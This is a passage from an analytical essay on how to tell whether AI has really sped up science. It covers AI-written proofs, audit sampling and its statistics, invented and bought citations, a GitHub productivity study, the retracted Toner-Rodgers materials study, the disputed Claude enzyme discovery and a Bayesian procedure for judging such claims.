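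Disclosed AI use is still too small to explain all the growth in mathematics papers. Contaldi (2026) finds that mathematics submissions to arXiv doubled within a year and that single-author papers rose by 70 percent. After a doubling, half of all papers are additional. If 24 percent of papers disclose AI use, they could account for less than half of the increase, even if none of them would exist without AI. The rest must come from undisclosed AI use or other causes.

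### Correct proofs that few people understand

Many mathematicians object less to errors than to proofs that teach them nothing. RMF24 quotes Buzzard as saying that correctness isn't enough, because mathematics is also about human understanding and AI is sometimes very bad at explaining. The mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss cites a paper that correctly solved a long-open problem but was little more than a makeshift draft. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

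Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warns that publishing discoveries in bulk without context or explanation could damage the field. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite his argument that the bottleneck is moving from finding proofs to verifying and explaining them and getting other mathematicians to accept them. In September 2026 more than two dozen Fields medallists signed a declaration that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as benchmarks.

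Henry Yuen's reaction to OpenAI's proof on one of his favourite problems shows how far checking a proof can be from understanding it. Yuen had proved a weaker theorem in 2016, and OpenAI's proof started where his paper left off. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the proof is correct, partly because it supposedly has a Lean version. But he expects to need time to digest it, and he finds OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning opaque.

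The reply is that a correct proof is progress whether or not people enjoy reading it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could by hand. Many mathematicians disliked the proof, but they no longer treat the question as open. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich said of the zeta result that a human who proved it would instantly receive a Fields Medal. It would be strange to count the theorem as progress only if a person had written the proof.

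The two follow-up papers on the zeta result support both sides. The bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant needed only the statement of OpenAI's theorem, so its author could use the theorem without understanding the proof. The paper that excluded a larger region had to reuse formulas from the proof, and even there Codex helped check references and search for better bounds. A correct but unreadable proof therefore belongs in a count of settled questions, but it is much weaker evidence that mathematicians can now solve the related problems that a well-explained proof would have helped with.

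## Choosing measures that cheap output does not inflate

Lean can reject a false proof in hours, but most sciences have no comparable check. Judging whether AI has sped up chemistry or medicine therefore requires a resistant measure, one that rises little when AI simply generates more papers, patents or predictions. No measure is completely resistant, but four tests help distinguish better measures from worse ones.

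### Four tests

A measure should make it expensive to get a false item counted. The producer's cost for each false item that gets through is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that a false item passes. If a worthless paper costs $10 to write and submit, and journals accept one in ten such papers, each worthless publication costs $100. If a drug trial costs $20 million and one useless drug in twenty passes, each useless drug that gets through costs $400 million. AI can cut the $100 to almost nothing but barely changes the $400 million, because most of the money in a trial goes on patients and the people who look after them.

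The checker should be independent, so that the producer can't decide the result. A check can be independent even when the producer runs it on its own equipment, as long as outsiders can repeat it. For example, when OpenAI checks its own proofs in Lean, anyone can run the check again. But an outsider can't repeat a test on a powder that only the producer's laboratory has handled.

Someone should also fix the list of targets beforehand, as Epoch AI did with its 68 Erdős problems, so that the producer can't leave out the failures. The list's value depends on which targets it includes, and it loses that value if the answers get into a system's training data.

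Finally, the measure should count use rather than supply. AI can propose ten times as many battery materials without making any battery company want ten times as many. People are selective about the results they use because using one normally takes time or money. The measure stops working if using a result no longer takes much time or money, as has happened with citations.

The table applies the tests to six measures. The delays are rough.

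| Measure | False items costly to pass? | Independent checker? | Targets fixed first? | Counts use? | Delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited random sample | Yes, if assessors check the substance | Yes, if outsiders run it | Yes, by the random draw | No | Weeks to months | Vague criteria, assessors who miss errors |
| Outside replication | Yes | Yes | Only if someone draws the studies at random | No | Months to years | People repeat famous or easy studies, and small replications miss real effects |
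| Experimental validation | Depends on the laboratory | Often not | Sometimes | No | Days to years | The producer picks easy targets and interprets its own data |
| Citations | No | Hardly | No | Only loosely | One to five years | Mass-produced papers, invented references, sales |
| Adoption | Partly | Yes, if the users have no tie to the producer | No | Yes | Months to years | Fashion, and users with no time to try new things |
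| Outcomes, such as approved treatments | Yes | Yes | Mostly, since trials state their aims in advance | Partly | 10 to 15 years for a drug | Few cases, many other causes, changes in the rules |

None of the six measures passes every test. An audit can show how many items are sound, and adoption shows whether anyone wants them, but neither shows both, so they work better together than alone.

### How to run an audit

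To estimate the share of items that are sound and new, an auditor should use a random number generator to sample from the complete list, including items the producer has since withdrawn. A showcase or the first few hundred entries would likely overstate that share, because producers usually put their best work where people will see it.

The auditor should write down the criteria before anyone looks at an item. The most important criterion is what counts as "new", which greatly affected the GNoME count. The criteria should also cover difficult cases, such as a sound result with a small error or an item that two assessors classify differently.

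The assessors shouldn't know who produced an item or which answer the auditor's client hopes for. It also helps to mix in some items whose status the auditor already knows, such as old compounds under unfamiliar formulas, because this measures the assessors' own error rate. Suppose they pass 90 percent of good items and mistakenly pass 10 percent of bad ones. If 30 percent of the sample passes, the true share is about 25 percent:

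true share = (share passed − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate) = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10)

If only 10 percent of the sample passes, the true share of good items could be zero. When good items are rare, a second team should therefore re-examine every item that passes.

Lepori and colleagues argue that language models are better at extracting meaning from text, for instance to sort documents into broad fields, than at judgments that depend on context, such as evaluating an individual paper. They recommend checking the models' output against human judgment. This suggests that auditors should use a model to look for near-duplicates and earlier reports, but leave the verdict to people.

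The result should come with an interval. If 60 of 100 sampled papers are sound and new, the true share probably lies between 50 and 69 percent. For arXiv's 40,363 submissions of September 2026, that would mean between about 20,000 and 28,000 sound and new papers. A reported figure of 24,218 would be far more precise than the sample allows.

### Ten crystals or three hundred

Small samples can still rule out extravagant claims. Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten entries at random from GNoME's list and found a close known relative for each. If a share p of the whole list had no such relative, the chance of drawing ten entries without finding one would be (1 − p)¹⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

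upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26 percent

Twenty-six percent of the 384,870 entries is about 100,000. The ten draws therefore rule out that most of the list is structurally new, but the number of new structures could still be anywhere from zero to about 100,000.

For larger samples, if none of n sampled items qualifies, the upper bound on the share that qualify is about 3/n. Bounding the share at 1 percent therefore takes about 300 draws with no novel entry. If each literature search took two hours, one chemist would need 15 weeks, which is modest compared with the effort of producing the list. Even with so low a share, the list could contain about 3,800 new structures that might be useful to a materials scientist, although somebody would still have to find them.

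The auditor also has to plan for finding a novel crystal. If one of the 300 is novel, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 percent, and the auditor needs about 473 draws with no more than one novel entry to bring it back to 1 percent. These bounds hold only if the assessors recognise every novel crystal they see. If they miss a fifth of them, 300 draws with no novel crystals found bound the share at 1.25 percent.

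When the final test is expensive, an audit can have two stages. The assessors might check a sample of 300 entries against the literature, find that 60 look new, and ask a laboratory to make 30 of those, chosen at random. If the laboratory succeeds with 15, the estimated share of entries that are both new and makeable is 20 percent times 50 percent, or 10 percent. The interval around that estimate has to include the uncertainty from both stages, so it will be wider than if all 300 entries had been tested for both.

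### Replication, and rerunning the same analysis

Replication tests whether a result appears again when someone collects new data, which an audit of documents can miss. AI has made it much easier to rerun an analysis on the original data, but this is a weaker test. It can catch coding mistakes and invented numbers, but not an association that arose by chance in the data. Most of the formulaic NHANES papers would probably pass, since the same analysis of the same people gives the same answer. Testing them properly would require data from a different group of people.

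Replications also miss some real effects, so psychology's 36 percent replication rate probably understates the share of original findings that were true. If the replications detected 80 percent of real effects and wrongly reported an effect in 5 percent of cases where none existed, about 41 percent of the original findings were true. If they detected only half of the real effects, the share was about 69 percent. The second assumption is plausible because published effects tend to be exaggerated, and a team that plans its sample around an exaggerated effect will recruit too few people.

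Errors in replications matter less when judging acceleration, because those that affect both periods alike largely cancel. The replications do need to be equally powerful in both periods. The choice of studies is a bigger problem. Researchers like to repeat results that are famous, surprising or testable without special equipment, and the mix may change from year to year. A replication rate can represent a field only if the studies are chosen at random.

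### When the producer's own laboratory does the validation

Experimental validation can be the strongest test, but in an automated laboratory the producer may choose the target, the recipe, the measurement and the rule for calling the result a success. If the software that proposed a compound was trained on the same databases as the software that identifies the product, the two programs can make the same mistake. For example, both might treat a known disordered crystal as a new ordered one, which is close to what outside chemists alleged about the A-Lab.

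Suppose 20 of 100 proposed compounds are real. An outside laboratory confirms 90 percent of the real ones and mistakenly confirms 5 percent of the others, so it reports 22 successes, of which 18 are real. The producer's laboratory confirms 95 percent of the real ones and 40 percent of the others, so it reports 51 successes, of which 19 are real. The producer's count is more than twice as high but includes only one more real compound.

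Automation adds a second problem because it makes it easy to try many recipes. If the software has a 5 percent chance of misreading any one failed attempt as a success, it has a 23 percent chance of misreading at least one of five failed recipes. The count of "validated" compounds can then grow, like the count of proposed ones, simply because the robots run for longer.

Producers can credibly test their own work. Drug companies usually pay for the trials of their own drugs, and regulators still rely on the results because the company has to state the main outcome in advance, assign patients at random, usually keep doctors and patients from knowing who got which treatment, and hand over the data. An automated laboratory could similarly publish its targets before it starts, release the raw X-ray patterns, analyse unlabelled samples of known compounds from outsiders, and send a random tenth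 of its products to another laboratory. The last step is the most important because it estimates how often the laboratory's own results are wrong.

### Citations that nobody earned

Citations are the usual remedy for inflated paper counts, since they seem to measure whether anyone found a paper useful. A citation used to take effort, because the citing author had to write a paper and presumably read at least part of the one cited. AI has reduced the need to do either.

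Some cited papers don't exist, which is clear evidence that authors cite papers without reading them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large bibliographic databases. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, but the failure rate was stable until late 2022. They treated the excess over that rate as references invented by language models. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central (a library of biomedical journal articles) and 1.91 percent on SSRN. They estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends of the first eight months continued.

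The audit of medical papers by Topaz and colleagues, which found invented references in one paper in 277 in early 2026, gives a much lower total. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares its 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Different methods may explain part of the gap. Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number and used AI to set aside formatting discrepancies, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Zhao and colleagues do not identify individual fakes, so their excess could include anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. Both teams find that the sharp rise began in mid-2024, and that timing is better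 established than either total.

Invented references directly add little to citation totals. Even if all of them credited real people, arXiv's total would rise by less than half a percent, and many don't, because their authors are invented too. But some are added to a real scientist's record. In Naddaf and Quill's *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac describes a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the cited work, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

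The real references in the same papers are probably a bigger problem. Real authors named in invented references had on average 58.3 percent more citations than authors in comparable genuine references. Zhao and colleagues found signs of a similar tilt toward highly cited authors in the valid references of papers that also contained unmatched ones. If researchers let a model pick their references, well-known scientists will gain citations from people who haven't read them. Removing a few bad papers wouldn't solve this, because most of the affected papers contain only a small share of invented references. Journals don't catch many invented references either, as 85.3 percent were still there when the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions.

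A paper can also gain real citations from large numbers of formulaic papers. Peter Degen has described how citations surged for a paper on a statistical method for projecting disease rates. Most came from papers by authors in China that analysed one public database, the Global Burden of Disease Study. *Paper mill or paper mine?* examined 713 of the articles in full and found that no single paper mill explained the surge. Many of the articles seemed to come from independent authors with shared resources, possibly including software from a company in Guangzhou that combines AI writing tools with ready-made analyses for particular databases. This explanation is tentative because more than 99 percent of the authors didn't publish their code.

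This required no cheating, since the authors used the method and cited it, as they should. But a hiring committee that saw the citation count would think the method had become far more important, when the main change was that papers using it had become easy to make.

Other citations are for sale. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, had a language model write 20 papers under the name of a fictional scientist. They gave him a Google Scholar profile and bought 50 citations from a company that sells them. In their survey of faculty at the world's ten highest-ranked universities, most respondents said they considered citations when evaluating candidates, and over 60 percent of those used Google Scholar to find the citations. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (2025) describes clusters of papers on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists,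 that appear to be AI-generated and cite one researcher's work disproportionately often.

Scientists who buy citations have been fairly easy to spot because single papers cited them many times. Ibrahim and colleagues studied five suspicious scientists, one of whom received exactly 45 citations from each of ten papers. They propose an index equal to the largest number n such that n papers each cite the scientist at least n times. The five scored between 23 and 45, whereas very few people in a random sample of 900 scored above 10. But if AI makes papers easy to produce, a seller who used to put 45 citations in each of 45 papers could put one in each of 2,025 papers, and the buyer's index would fall from 45 to 1.

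### Counting only citations from strangers

Independent uptake means use of a result by people with no tie to those who produced it. The obvious way to measure it is to discard citations from the author's own circle. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) offers a free tool that does this. It removes citations from the author, co-authors, co-authors of co-authors, and people at the same institution, then reports the rest as a percentage of all citations whose authors it can place. A planned step would also look for ties through journals' editorial boards.

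Alam demonstrates the tool on his own record. Of 119 classifiable citations, 12 were his own and six came from direct co-authors, which leaves 101, or 84.9 percent, from other people. For six other, unnamed researchers, that share ranged from 64 to 86 percent.

This works well against self-citation and small citation rings, but much less well against the new kinds of inflation. If a researcher with the same record as Alam's bought 50 citations from strangers, the score would rise from 84.9 to 89.3 percent, because the tool finds ties in public records of papers and affiliations, which don't show payments. Citations to the disease-projection method would also count as external if the citing authors were independent, as *Paper mill or paper mine?* suggests. An invented reference that a database credited to a real scientist would count too, since the citing author is usually a stranger.

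The filter also discards good evidence. In a small field where most people have worked together, a scientist's closest colleagues may be the only ones able to test a result, and they may have strong reasons to challenge it. Members of a collaboration with a thousand authors have ties to almost everyone who might cite them. Alam cautions that the score shows where citations come from, not how good the work is, that nobody has validated it yet, and that it shouldn't decide hiring, promotion or funding.

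A better approach is to read a random sample of the citing papers and check whether each one's main result would have failed if the cited result had been wrong. Most citations don't meet that standard, because they only mention earlier work in passing. If a paper has 1,800 citations from strangers, and 12 in a random sample of 100 depend on its result, the estimate is 216 real uses, with an interval of roughly 120 to 360. That estimate would be much harder to inflate than the citation count.

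Even this doesn't fully deal with the disease-projection papers, which did depend on the method. Those papers faced no penalty for being wrong, because nobody was likely to check their projections or act on them. The strongest uptake comes from users who would notice a failure and lose something because of it, such as crystallographers who start from an AlphaFold prediction or a company that puts its own money into manufacturing a new compound.

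### What happened to software

Nobody has yet followed AI's effect on science through every stage, from the first draft of a result to its use by others, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) have done this for software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, they tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers then were less likely to be using such tools already.

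The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone on a task. The table gives the estimated combined effect of adopting all three. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents because they can't publish a release themselves.

| What is counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
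|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

One could therefore report that AI had made the same developers, using the same tools, 17 times as productive or 30 percent more productive. The popular figure of a 180 percent increase is for commits.

Demirer and colleagues then measured use in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, though hardly at all in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. MIT Sloan's summary also reports no matching increase in downloads or user reviews.

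The results for individual developers are fairly convincing. People might adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look good, but Demirer and colleagues found smaller lasting effects when they applied the same method to non-AI products. The burst of activity soon faded for a paid GitHub subscription without AI features. The increase in commits settled at 23 percent for the popular tool Docker, compared with 109 percent for interactive agents. The effect on releases is less certain and differs by tool, at 29 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code and about zero for OpenAI's Codex.

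Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the fact that people still review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one makes up for a lack of the other, and a value below 1 means the two mostly have to grow together. The harmonic mean that Jones used to model research corresponds to 0.5, so if research resembled software, extra AI output would make up for scarce human effort even less than he assumed. However, the estimate comes from autocomplete and a deliberately simple model, and newer agents already do some of the later steps.

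The flat figures for use are harder to interpret. The new apps may be poor, or good ones may need more than three months to be discovered, and the study doesn't show which. Total use might also stay flat even if every new app were better than the one it replaced, because people have limited time to spend on apps. Scientists' reading time is limited too, so it is better to measure whether users switched to the new results and did better with them than whether total use went up.

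The comparison with software could overstate or understate the gains in science. A developer can publish an app within days and without a referee, while a drug needs years of trials, so the gains might shrink more in medicine. But one important theorem or drug can matter even if thousands of other results find no users, and the marketplace totals don't reflect that. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the value.

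### Slow, sparse and open to gaming

Critics can object that these measures take too long, produce too few data points, and will become as unreliable as paper counts as soon as anyone rewards them. Each objection has some merit.

Slowness is a much more serious problem for outcome measures than for audits. A ministry that wants to know this year whether a surge in papers reflects real progress can't wait 15 years for approved drugs, but it can have a few hundred papers read within months. Audits are slow mostly because nobody has paid for them in advance. Slow measures can also help calibrate fast ones. If earlier groups of drugs that did well in Phase 2 usually went on to approval, Phase 2 results are a reasonable early guide, at least until companies start choosing trials to make their drugs look good at that stage.

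Counts of rare discoveries can test claims of a large speedup much better than claims of a small one. Amodei guesses that AI could raise biology's major discoveries from about one a year to at least ten. If independent judges fixed the standard for "major" in advance, a true tenfold acceleration would almost certainly produce four or more such discoveries in its first year, which would have about a 2 percent chance of happening at the old rate. A doubling would take about nine years to detect reliably, and a 50 percent rise about 30. A modest speedup therefore has to be tested with weaker measures that supply more data, but someone who claims a revolution has no such reason to rely on them.

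Chance and changes in procedure can also distort small counts of outcomes. If a regulator approves 50 new drugs a year on average, chance alone will often move the total by about seven. A year with 60 approvals would be weak evidence of faster progress, particularly if the regulator had just begun to accept shorter trials or had cleared a backlog.

Gaming is the hardest objection to answer, because Goodhart's law applies even to well-designed measures. But some of them make cheating less rewarding. Suppose a producer has 1,000 items, 200 of them good. In an audit of 300 items, about 60 should pass, which gives a deflated count of 200 with an interval of roughly 160 to 250. If the producer adds 9,000 worthless items, about six of 300 should pass. The deflated count is still 200, but the interval runs from about 75 to 430. If the reward is based on the lower end of the interval, the producer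 loses more than half of the credit by padding the list. The other way to influence an audit is to remove bad items, which everyone should want.

That defence works against false and duplicate items, but it doesn't stop a producer from filling a list with results that are sound, new and trivial. A reward for sound results would encourage this, because a laboratory paid for each confirmed compound will make the easy ones. To resist this, someone has to choose important targets before the work begins or track what users do with the results. People who want the reward will then lobby over the choice of targets or recruit friendly users.

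How easily a measure can be gamed depends on what it is used for. If a university pays a bonus every year for outside replications, it will eventually get replications of findings nobody doubted. A company has very little opportunity to adapt to a one-off audit of its claim if the sample is drawn after the claim is published and the company learns the assessors' names only after the audit.

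## Deciding when a claim of faster science is confirmed

A claim of faster science counts as confirmed only when it has passed tests it would probably have failed if it were false, and few announcements come with such tests. People often act on these claims within days, although an audit takes months.

### How people come to accept claims too early

People often test an easier claim in place of the original. For example, they test "AI has made chemistry faster" by looking up whether chemists published twice as many papers. If the number of papers did double, hardly anyone notices that the claim about chemistry is still untested. Converting output into years of work, as Hassabis did for AlphaFold, makes the substitution harder to notice, because a year of work sounds like a unit of progress.

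Delays in correcting findings can make a field appear to speed up. Suppose a field reports 100 findings every year, and other researchers overturn 20 of them over the next four years. At the end of 2026, all 100 of that year's findings still stand, but only 80 of those from 2022 do. Someone who counted the findings still standing would see a 25 percent rise, though nothing in the field had changed. A fair comparison gives both years' findings the same time to be corrected, and that time can be long, since the A-Lab's correction took 26 months.

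Producers also choose which results to announce and can leave out the failures. They usually decide which results count as new, which is how an OpenAI executive mistakenly announced already published solutions to ten Erdős problems as new.

### The study of 1,018 materials scientists

A study from late 2024 seemed to avoid most of these problems. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), by a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described a randomized trial at a large, unnamed American company. According to the paper, the company gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed new materials. It introduced the tool in three waves starting in May 2022 and chose at random which teams went first, so the teams still waiting could serve as a comparison group.

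Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patent applications and produced 17 percent more prototypes using new materials. After allowing for costs, he put the gain in research efficiency at only 13 to 15 percent, a figure that attracted much less attention. Output rose by 81 percent among the top tenth of scientists and hardly at all among the bottom third.

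If the data had been real, this would have been some of the best evidence available, because random assignment removes the worry that productive scientists adopt AI sooner. The reported gains also shrank from one stage to the next, as they later did in the study of software developers on GitHub.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, called the work "fantastic", and his colleague David Autor said he was "floored". Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service among those that referred to it. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that testimony to Congress cited the work in November 2024, the month it went online.

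On 5 January 2025 the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the paper's integrity. He thought the tool seemed too good for its supposed date. He knew of only two American materials companies with as many scientists as the paper described, 3M and Corning, and he didn't see why either would keep such a success secret. Both companies later told Dugan and Lahart that they hadn't run the trial or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. At the end of January, Corning complained to WIPO about the web address corningresearch.com, and WIPO found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. A draft of the paper from April 2024 also put the scientists in 421 teams, while one from September put them in 221.

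In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and wanted the paper withdrawn. arXiv removed it, according to an editor's note to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). MIT kept its review confidential, so outsiders don't know exactly what it found. Dugan and Lahart write that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the whole study. Toner-Rodgers, who didn't respond to the reporters, told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them.

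*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a materials scientist, lists warning signs that readers could have noticed in Toner-Rodgers's paper. Nearly every outcome was clear and statistically significant, the mix of materials didn't quite fit any known company, and a graph of the materials' novelty looked much like one from a paper on drugs. The blogger, who hadn't read the paper before the scandal, admits that these signs are easier to see in hindsight. Peer review might not have stopped the paper, since the journal had already invited a revised version, according to Toner-Rodgers's website.

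If the paper had named the company, anyone could have checked the patent figure once the applications became public. Because the company was anonymous, readers had to trust one student's account of the materials, patents and prototypes.

The disavowal removes evidence for acceleration without adding any against it. A reader who thought the claim 20 percent likely before reading the paper and 70 percent likely afterward should go back to 20 percent. Dropping to 5 percent would treat the discredited study as evidence that AI doesn't help.

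### The enzyme system that Claude found

The Anthropic case is harder to judge because the enzyme system it concerns exists. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) presented the first result from Anthropic's new biology laboratory. Anthropic said that Claude, its AI model, had "autonomously discovered" the system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system, which Anthropic named ART, has three parts: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as a similar row of repeats.

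*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists told Claude to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. Over 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions narrowed about 200,000 groups of these enzymes down to 19 reports for people to read. One agent noticed a row of repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that the row produces a set of separate short RNAs, but they hadn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs. In their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues only suggest that the RNAs direct the enzyme.

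Amodei told the UN Security Council on the day of the announcement that the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new way to edit genes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards.

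Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNAs over a year ago from the same experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found on its own. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude and worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

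Both sides could be mostly right. Mestre hadn't published, so ART could be new to the literature but already known in Copenhagen. A claim of acceleration depends on whether his drafts reached the model. If they did, Claude may have repeated a human finding. If they didn't, two groups reached the same result separately, which makes the pattern more likely to be real and suggests that AI can do in a day part of the work that took specialists much longer. An outside auditor could search the training data for Mestre's text and sequences, but no one has announced such an audit.

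Anthropic reran the search ten times and never found the repeats again, according to Infobae's *Claude halló un sistema enzimático parecido a CRISPR* (2026). This counts slightly against a leak, since a model trained on information about the system might have found it more often. It also weakens the claim about speed. Anthropic compared the original search's 21 hours with the weeks or months an expert would need. If each rerun took as long as the original, finding ART once took about ten days of running time in total. The reruns may have found other things, though, and a company can run several searches at once.

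Scientists also disagreed about how much was new. The same Infobae report quotes Dimitri Perrin, of Queensland University of Technology, as saying that the enzyme was already known and only the suspicion of a larger system is new. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) traces the enzyme to a virus genome published in 2021 without a description of the repeats or the partner gene. Other laboratories studied related viruses in 2022 and 2023 and didn't report the repeats either. Perrin is right about the enzyme, but the pattern had been in public data for five years without being reported in these studies.

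A discovery speeds up science only by how much sooner it came than someone else would have made it. Mestre's group had apparently already found ART, and in the same week a team that included Stanford researchers described similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes. If Mestre had been six months from publishing, Claude brought ART to other scientists about six months early. Nobody knows the actual figure, and it would matter much more if ART turned out to edit genes. So far there is good evidence that Claude noticed a real pattern, but almost no evidence about whether biology is moving faster.

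### How far evidence should move a belief

In both cases people needed to ask how likely the same evidence would have been if the claim were false. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a new belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks a claim of faster science is 20 percent likely to be true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Papers then triple. If the chance of that is 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.8 when it is false, because AI makes papers easy to write either way, the odds rise by a factor of 1.125 and the probability rises to 22 percent. If confirmed findings double instead, and the chance of that is 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.05 when it is false, the odds rise by a factor of 12, to 3 to 1, and the probability rises to 75 percent.

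| Evidence | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers triple | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Papers don't triple | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11% |
| Confirmed findings double | 0.6 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Confirmed findings don't double | 0.4 | 0.95 | 10% |
| Drug approvals haven't risen after three years | 0.95 | 0.97 | 20% |

Nearly everyone expected the number of papers to triple, so we would learn more if it didn't than if it did. A lack of extra drug approvals after three years is very weak evidence against the claim that science has sped up, because drugs take far longer than that to develop.

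These chances are judgments, and the most important is usually the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is false. If a field that hadn't sped up had a 0.2 chance of doubling its confirmed findings, say because laboratories had cleared a backlog of old candidates, belief in the claim would rise only to 43 percent. One way to estimate this chance is to look at how often confirmed findings doubled in fields or periods without AI.

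Several results from one source are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a study reports more materials, more patents and more prototypes, and each result has an 80 percent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. A reader who initially gives the claim a 20 percent chance and treats the results as independent would raise that to 94 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that someone invented the data, so that all three results would look good whether or not the claim is true, the reader should only go up to 70 percent. More favourable results from the same dataset could never raise the figure above 83 percent, so the reader would need data from another source to go higher.

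### A procedure

Someone other than the producer should carry out these steps, and should finish the first three before looking at any results.

1. State the claim and the field in one sentence that could turn out to be false. "AI has sped up chemistry" is too vague to fail. The sentence should give a factor and a place, and should make clear whether the claim is that a field moves faster or that AI is the cause.
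2. Fix the baseline period. Several years are better than one, because almost anything looks fast next to a bad year such as 2020, when the pandemic closed laboratories. Leave out the years in which people were still adopting the tools.
3. Name the measures and the thresholds, including the result that would count against the claim. Otherwise someone can try ten measures and report the one that passed by luck.
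4. Require two measures with different filters, so that one kind of mistake can't produce both. Two different organisations should hold the data. Toner-Rodgers's three measures would have failed this requirement.
5. Wait out a stated correction period, based on how long corrections have taken in that field. Until it ends, call a favourable verdict provisional.
6. Allow reversal. Date the verdict, write down which discoveries would overturn it, and decide who will tell the people who have relied on it. Acemoglu and Autor made their loss of confidence public because the paper was still shaping discussion of AI and science.

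### The procedure applied to an invented claim

Suppose a company that sells AI to chemists announces that AI has doubled the pace at which they discover catalysts for making hydrogen from water. As evidence, it says that reports of new catalysts have quadrupled and that its software has done "9,000 years of laboratory work". A government agency is considering moving $100 million from ordinary laboratory grants to AI-driven laboratories, and it initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the pace has doubled.

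The agency rewrites the claim as "chemists now find at least twice as many new, working catalysts a year as before". This claim covers only pace, so the agency will investigate the cause separately. The baseline is the three years before the software came out. The test year is the third year after its release, and the first two years don't count.

For its main measure, the agency will draw 200 reported catalysts at random from each period and pay outside laboratories to check that each is new and works as described. It requires an estimated ratio of at least 2, with the lower end of the interval above 1.5. The other measure is the number of new catalysts that hydrogen companies with no tie to the inventors test each year in their own pilot plants. This number must reach 1.5 times the baseline, a lower threshold because companies take time to try new catalysts. The agency sets the correction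 period at 30 months, a little longer than the A-Lab's correction took.

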